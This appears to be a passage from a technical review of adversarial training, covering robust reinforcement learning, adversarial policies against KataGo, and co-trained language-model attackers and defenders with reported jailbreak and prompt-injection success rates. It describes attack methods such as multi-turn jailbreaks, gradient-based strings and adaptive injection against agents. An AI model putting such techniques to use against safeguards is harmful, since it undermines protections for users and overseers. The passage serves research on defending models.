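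These are worst-case results, and the problem may be much easier for a particular robot or simulator. *Improved Hardness Results* notes that many algorithms find approximate local solutions efficiently when the objective is concave for the adversary and the players' constraints are separate. A designer can arrange this by letting the adversary choose probabilities for a finite list of environments instead of the weights of a network, which makes the expected cost linear in the adversary's choice. The controller's problem is still non-convex, so its solution may be only locally good.

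### A gap between a policy and its multipliers

Safety constraints can create another kind of duality gap. Suppose an agent must maximise its worst-case return from one reward while keeping its worst-case return from a second reward above a threshold ρ. A common method gives the second player a Lagrange multiplier λ, the price of falling short:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \left\{V_0(\pi)-\lambda\left(\rho-V_1(\pi)\right)\right\}.$$

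V₀ and V₁ are worst-case returns, each with its own worst-case kernel. Duality holds if we can swap the order of optimization over the policy and the multiplier without changing the value.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, show that in general they cannot. In their example, the agent earns the main reward in state s₀ and the constraint reward in s₁. One action always stays in s₀. The other stays with probability p and otherwise visits s₁ for one step. Let p lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and let the discount factor be ½. If the agent chooses the second action with probability z, then

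$$V_0=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875z},\qquad V_1=\frac{0.125z}{0.5+0.0625z}.$$

Ma and colleagues use a threshold of 1 in their numerical illustration, but V₁ cannot exceed 2/9. A threshold of 0.1 shows the gap correctly. To meet it, the agent must choose z ≥ 0.421, and its best guaranteed return is 1.727. If the multiplier is chosen first, the lowest achievable value is 1.755, at λ ≈ 2.45. At that λ, the agent's best responses are z = 0, which violates the constraint, and z = 1, which more than satisfies it, but not the intermediate choice z = 0.421.

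The gap of 0.027 vanishes if p is known. Every step is spent in one of the two states, so V₀ + V₁ is always 2 and the trade-off between the two returns is a straight line. If p is unknown, the worst case for V₀ is p = 0.25 and the worst case for V₁ is p = 0.75, and the trade-off becomes a curve that lies below the line between its endpoints.

Drawing a policy at random for each episode can fill in the missing points. An agent that uses z = 1 in 45 per cent of episodes and z = 0 in the rest has a constraint return of 0.1 and a main return of 1.755, which closes the duality gap. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that such mixtures close the gap in general, provided some policy satisfies the constraints strictly. The constraint then holds on average over the draws, but not for every policy drawn; in the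 example, it fails in 55 per cent of episodes.

Zhang and colleagues compute the worst case separately for each policy drawn from a mixture, so their mixtures also do not hedge against the adversary. Under this definition, an even mixture of "always heads" and "always tails" has a worst-case cost of 1 in matching pennies, because the adversary in effect sees which policy was drawn.

Ma and colleagues avoid multipliers. When the current policy violates a constraint, their algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation, and otherwise it updates the policy to raise the main return. The algorithm's guarantee allows a shortfall proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, and further training does not remove this allowance.

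### What the remedies restore

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) replaces the single adversary with a population. A related method from game theory, the double oracle algorithm, keeps a list of choices for each player and finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. A best-response oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to a given opponent, then supplies an addition to each list. The algorithm repeats these steps until neither player would gain from the addition. If both players have finitely many choices and the oracles are exact, the result is an equilibrium of the full game in mixtures.

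An adversary list is also enough to repair the example with the cost 0.2xy − cos y. If the list contains only y = π, the controller chooses x = −1, which has a true worst-case cost of 1.65. The oracle then adds y ≈ −3.34. With both on the list, the controller's best choice is x ≈ −0.016, with a cost of at most 0.990 against either one. The true worst-case cost of that choice is 1.010, so the robust value must lie between 0.990 and 1.010.

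This calculation relies on an oracle that searches the adversary's whole range. In reinforcement learning, the oracle is another training run, which may miss the best reply, in which case neither bound is guaranteed. A population can restore missing mixtures and help the search escape a local solution, but it can't guarantee a global one.

Zhang and colleagues search for policies by pairing a best-response policy with a no-regret update of the multipliers, then return the mixture of all the policies found. The method computes upper and lower bounds on the value and stops when they are close. It converges if the best responses and the bounds are exact. Finding the best response is the hard part, because in general the agent cannot optimise its action in each state separately. Zhang and colleagues give an efficient way to find it for one kind of uncertainty set, in which the adversary can arbitrarily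 replace a fixed fraction of each transition probability.

In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) also draw on online learning and approximate the adversary's best response by sampling. They point out that the robust objective can be unhelpful. If the adversary can choose a snowstorm and a speed at which no driver could avoid a crash, every policy has the same worst case, so every policy is robustly optimal, including one that crashes in good weather.

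For this reason, So and colleagues look for the largest set of conditions that some policy can survive, and train on that set. Because their systems are deterministic, one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, while a crash may only mean that the current policy is poor. In simulated control tasks, their method covered over 50 per cent more of the challenging initial conditions than the best existing method.

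Regularisation can also stabilise the search. In the game xy, the small penalties in the table turn the outward spiral into an inward one. The solution stays at zero only because the penalties are centred there. Centring the controller's penalty at x = 1 would move the solution to about x = 0.01 and y = 0.10. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) regularises the adversary so that the agent faces progressively harder environments, and reports better robustness than its baselines on two tasks.

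Strong regularisation can create a saddle point. Adding (k/2)x² − (k/2)y² to sin(x + y) makes the game convex in the controller's variable x and concave in the adversary's variable y when k > 1. But the curvature of the penalties then exceeds that of the original cost, so a policy that is robust in the new game may not be robust in the old one.

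## How do adversarially trained policies fare against new adversaries?

A policy that beats its training adversary may still lose to a different one. Experimenters can check this by freezing the policy and comparing its results against the original adversary with its results against a new one, trained against the frozen policy under the same rules. If the policy does much worse against the new adversary, it has a weakness that the first one missed, but similar results don't prove that the policy is robust.

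An attack that no policy could withstand is not evidence of poor training, so it also matters how well the best possible policy would have done. In the board game Go, unlike in most tasks, the best achievable result is clear.

### Why Go is informative

The rules of Go specify what an adversary may do, so a policy cannot fail because its designer chose the wrong ambiguity set. The game is zero-sum, with no chance moves or hidden information, and most rule sets ensure that every game ends by forbidding repeated positions. Working backwards from the final positions therefore gives a best move in every position, and two players who follow these moves are at a saddle point without randomising. If draws are impossible, one colour can always force a win, so a perfect player that plays each colour equally often wins at least half of its games against any opponent.

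*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to expect robustness in Go. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they don't have to sacrifice ordinary playing strength to become robust.

### Attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play), and it chooses moves by searching ahead with a neural network. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started from random weights and trained on games against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

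The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to prevent this and trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring, which is why the attack is called "cyclic".

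With 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move, KataGo plays better than the best humans. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that at this setting the cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the original program and 95.7 per cent against the patched one. Even with ten million visits, the original lost 72 per cent of its games. Since a perfect player would lose at most half, the original at 4,096 visits falls short of the robust value by at least 47 percentage points.

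The adversary loses to most amateurs, so it is not a better Go player than KataGo. Training it took less than 14 per cent of KataGo's compute, and human experts have since learned its strategy and beaten several superhuman programs with it. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit, but KataGo's self-play evidently stopped far from one.

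### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contained the cyclic attack. By May 2023 the program won 94.1 per cent of its games against the original cyclic adversary even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this version, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

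Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of the same defence and two others. For the first of these two, they trained a program over nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved program. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

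| Defended program | New adversary | Its win rate | Visits by the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round program | Last adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round program | "Atari" | 81% | 512 |

None of the defences withstood newly trained adversaries. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but it lost to a new cyclic one and to a "gift" attack that makes it give up two stones for no reason. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary beat the May 2024 version. The gift adversary used 6 per cent as much compute as the program it beat, and the atari adversary used less than 5 per cent. The vision transformer, which *Adversarial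 policies in Go* describes as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, remained vulnerable to the original cyclic attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, but only 27 per cent at 65,536. Perfect play is out of reach, so every program has some weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by how much compute an attacker needs to find one.

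### Which condition failed in Go?

Go has a saddle point, so a duality gap between unrestricted policies can't explain the failure. Either KataGo's network can't represent a robust policy, or training did not find one.

In matching pennies, alternating training fails because the controller forgets its answer to the previous adversary. That does not explain the nine-round experiment, where the program still beat almost all earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits, probably because its training data still included games against them. It struggled against new variants of the same attack, which differed in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. To a human these differences are slight, and the variants are equally easy to defend against. The training adversaries covered too few variants, and what the program learned from them did not generalise.

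The vision transformer has the same weakness as the convolutional network, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation, but both networks might still be unable to represent the robust policy. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program has little incentive to explore unusual positions when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. They can't confirm this because all three of their defences use self-play. A set of weights for the same network that withstands new adversaries would be evidence that training is at fault, but nobody has produced one.

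*Adversarial policies in Go* notes that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. A high score against a known adversary is therefore weak evidence that a program will withstand new ones.

### Simulated robots under new conditions

In control tasks, a designer also has to choose the adversary's set. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a training method called RAPO, whose set contains, for each state and action, every distribution over next states within relative entropy ε of a reference kernel p̂. If v is the value of the next state, the worst average value over the set is

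$$\min_{H(p|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[v]=\max_{\theta>0}\left\{-\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-v/\theta}\right]-\theta\epsilon\right\}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula for a hard limit, with the signs changed because the agent maximises a return. A small network predicts θ for each state and action, so the method doesn't need to search for the worst distribution directly. The formula requires the θ that maximises the right-hand side, but the network's training loss lowers the result. The algorithm relies on a separate numerical step to bring θ back within the entropy budget.

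RAPO builds its reference kernel from several simulators with different physical parameters. Each simulator is deterministic, so a kernel built from only one would assign probability zero to every outcome but one, and the adversary could not change anything without an infinite penalty. A second adversary gives more weight to the simulators in which the current policy does badly, within its own entropy limit.

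The paper compares RAPO with four other methods:

- PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no protection against model error.
- PPO with domain randomisation.
- EPOpt, which trains on the worst outcomes among sampled simulators.
- RARL, the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues.

The tests used a simulated two-legged walker and scaled mass, inertia, friction or motor torque, one at a time, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. Training covered factors from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside that range, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside it, RAPO's returns stayed high while PPO's collapsed.

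A second task was to steer a drone so that a load hanging from a cable followed a set path. In training, the load weighed at most 0.25 kg and the cable was at most 0.5 m long. The new conditions doubled both maximums and the range of random forces.

| Method | Crashes in new conditions | Error in new conditions (cm) | Error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
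| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, so they probably understate RAPO's advantage. The crash rates are less certain. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO did have no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

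These results are encouraging, but the robustness theorem does not explain them, because the new conditions lie outside the training range and no reweighting of the training simulators could produce them. Even a test inside the range may fall outside the ambiguity set. If the reference kernel mixes ten simulators equally and they lead to different next states, a world that always follows one simulator has a relative entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 at every step, which may exceed the set's limit.

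The main tests also use parameter values that the experimenters chose in advance, not an adversary trained on the finished policy, and the walker tests change only one parameter at a time. The paper concludes from a map of predicted values that RAPO leaves no blind spots, but the predictions come from the same network that guided training. A stronger test would freeze the policy and train an adversary to choose the forces and parameters within stated limits.

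RARL did not meet several of the theory's conditions, including using mixtures of policies and searching exactly for the worst disturbance. We can't attribute its 25 per cent crash rate to any of these unmet conditions, because RAPO differs from RARL in both its adversary and its simulators. Removing either of RAPO's two adversaries made the walker less robust, so both help against these particular changes.

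### Training language models against an attacker

In the language-model version of the game, the attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender, which then answers. Another language model judges the result. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Training includes harmless requests so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

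Liu and colleagues, whose equilibrium theorem the first section described, call their method Self-RedTeam. One network plays both attacker and defender, and the rewards for harmful answers and wrong refusals are zero-sum. Both players also receive rewards for following a set format, and the attacker receives a reward for preserving the meaning of the request.

Liu and colleagues argue that their theorem still holds if these terms act as constraints on the players. But as the first section explained, their proof uses the fallback of refusing every request, and a ban on refusing harmless requests rules that out. The proof also lets the attacker send the same harmful prompt every time, although the constraints require it to be able to produce harmless prompts too.

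Sharing one network between the players raises another problem, because an update to the shared weights can change both strategies at once. An equilibrium guarantees only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The defender's answers to its own attacker became almost entirely harmless during training, but new attacks succeeded more often. X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns of conversation, succeeded against the seven-billion-parameter version in 80 per cent of cases, down from 88 per cent before training. Prompts from WildJailbreak, a fixed collection of disguised requests, succeeded against a version twice as large 37 per cent of the time after self-play and 51 per cent after training on fixed attacks. This suggests that training against an adaptive attacker helps. The comparison cannot show whether the remaining failures come from sharing weights, because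 both models use a single network.

### Why some researchers gave up the zero-sum form

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use a method called AdvGame, in which the attacker and the defender are separate networks. They drop the zero-sum reward because it would let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker is instead rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful.

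This makes the attacker's task more relevant but gives up a guarantee. In a zero-sum game, a defender's equilibrium policy limits its loss against every opponent. In other games, the policy may work only against an opponent with the expected aims. Suppose a defender can guard against trick A or trick B, but not both. If unguarded, the defender loses 1 to trick A, and the attacker gains 1. An unguarded defender loses 10 to trick B, but the attacker always loses by using it. At equilibrium the attacker never uses B, so the defender always guards against A and would lose 10 to anyone who used B. A defender that guarded against B with probability 10/11, and against A otherwise, would have an expected loss of at most 0.91 against either trick.

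Paulus and colleagues derive a unique Nash equilibrium for their game, in which each player's reward includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They assume that each player can choose its output probabilities separately for every input. At equilibrium, the defender's policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(R/β) and rescales, where R is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight. Harmful answers become rarer but never reach probability zero if the reference model can produce them.

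The derivation also treats the defender as if it knew which request lay behind each prompt. If one prompt could come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best answer would depend on how often the attacker used that prompt for each, so the defender could not solve its problem independently of the attacker.

AdvGame's models withstood attacks much better than Self-RedTeam's, but the change of game may not be the main reason. Paulus and colleagues also trained an intermediate version with separate networks and non-zero-sum rewards that, like Self-RedTeam, gives each answer a numerical score. The full method instead compares pairs of answers, and it generates training examples with a running average of the network's past weights. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 16.8 per cent for Self-RedTeam, 14.9 for the intermediate version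 and 4.7 for the full method. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 41.1, 22.3 and 8.5 per cent, so most of the improvement there came with the separate networks and non-zero-sum rewards. No experiment separates the effect of the zero-sum reward from that of shared weights.

### A safe answer to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the opposed safety rewards but uses separate networks. It models the exchange as a sequential game in which the defender sees the prompt before answering. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

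Their theorem defines an answer as safe if its reward is non-negative, and assumes that every prompt has at least one safe answer, such as a refusal. A defender that always maximises its reward then gives only safe answers. This conclusion is stronger than that of Liu and colleagues, whose theorem limits only the average reward when the defender's answers are random. But it follows almost directly from the definition of the equilibrium, and it holds whatever the attacker's aims are.

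Wen and colleagues describe the exact equilibrium as generally intractable and approximate it by alternating updates, so the defender trains only on the prompts its attackers produce. The defender's rate of harmful answers to HarmBench requests fell with training from 26 to 13 per cent when the requests were undisguised, and from 75 to 55 per cent under AutoDAN-turbo, the strongest of the five attack methods tested.

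Wen and colleagues' comparison gives mixed evidence on whether the attacker needs to adapt. When the defender was trained against a frozen attacker, 12.7 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks on it succeeded, compared with 19.8 per cent for the full method. But that defender answered only 81 per cent of harmless requests on another test, compared with 94.5 per cent for the full method. The adaptive attacker seems to have improved the balance between safety and helpfulness more than it improved safety. In AdvGame, by contrast, freezing the attacker raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent.

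### An attacker that repeats itself

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train an attacker and a defender as separate networks, alternating between them every ten steps. Both learn with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacker gains and the defender loses when an answer fulfils a harmful request. The defender also earns a reward for helpful answers to harmless requests, and the attacker earns one for well-written prompts that stay on the subject, so the complete game isn't zero-sum. The paper does not claim that training reaches an equilibrium.

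Training against an attacker with 14 billion parameters instead of seven billion reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender from 31.7 to 21.2 per cent. However, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6 to 88.8 per cent.

The attackers tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request. An equilibrium may require the attacker to mix many strategies, as in matching pennies, so a defender trained against only a few could be unprepared for the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this as one reason their defender still failed on 24 per cent of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, a collection of human-written role-playing attacks. They tried two techniques to keep the attacker's output varied, but neither restored a real variety of strategies, so they could not test whether variety would make the defender more robust.

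### Comparing the four methods

All four studies trained a defender from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives percentages before and after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' figures are for the defender trained against the larger attacker. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model.

| Measure | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
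|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 to 48.9 | 69.6 to 8.5 | 70.1 to 19.8 | 85.9 to 21.2 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 30.5 to 18.5 | 45.0 to 7.2 | 44.4 to 25.3 | not reported |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2 to 97.9 | 100 to 94.4 | 99.2 to 96.8 | 99.2 to 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 33.4 to 34.9 | 29.9 to 27.6 | 33.7 to 33.2 | not reported |

Reported attack success rates for the same untrained model on WildJailbreak range from 69.6 to 86.4 per cent, which suggests that differences in judging and testing are large. The columns therefore don't support a precise ranking of the methods. Comparisons within one study are safer. Paulus and colleagues used PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt in response to the target's answers, and found success rates of 7.2 per cent against their own model and 37.2 per cent against Self-RedTeam's. Wen and colleagues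 found 25.3 per cent for MAGIC and 31.9 per cent for Self-RedTeam.

The effect on helpfulness also depends on the model. AdvGame's training barely reduced helpfulness in the Qwen model, but a defender based on Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8 per cent.

AdvGame did less well against an attack unlike those in its training. The attacker in AdvGame's training writes readable text, whereas GCG uses the defender's gradients to find strings that are often nonsensical. GCG succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time against AdvGame's Qwen model and 23.4 per cent against Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of training, so this failure comes from the set of attacks they chose rather than from failing to solve the game within that set.

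### Attackers trained on the finished model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeat most published defences for language models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested three recent models as agents that process outside content, in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3 to 19.0 per cent of the time over 15 rounds in which the attacker could learn from earlier answers.

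Part of that rise may come from repetition alone, since 15 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 14 per cent of the time. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

PAIR and similar methods adapt their prompts to the finished defender, but they don't train a new attacking policy against it, as the Go researchers did. None of the four co-training studies includes that test in its main results. Bullwinkel and colleagues did train attackers against a frozen model, GPT-4.1. With a single prompt, a 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 33 per cent of HarmBench requests before training and 79.5 per cent afterwards. With up to five turns of conversation, its success rate rose from 60 to 91 per cent. They could use the same procedure on their own finished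 defenders, and a low success rate there would be much stronger evidence of robustness than a low score on fixed prompts.
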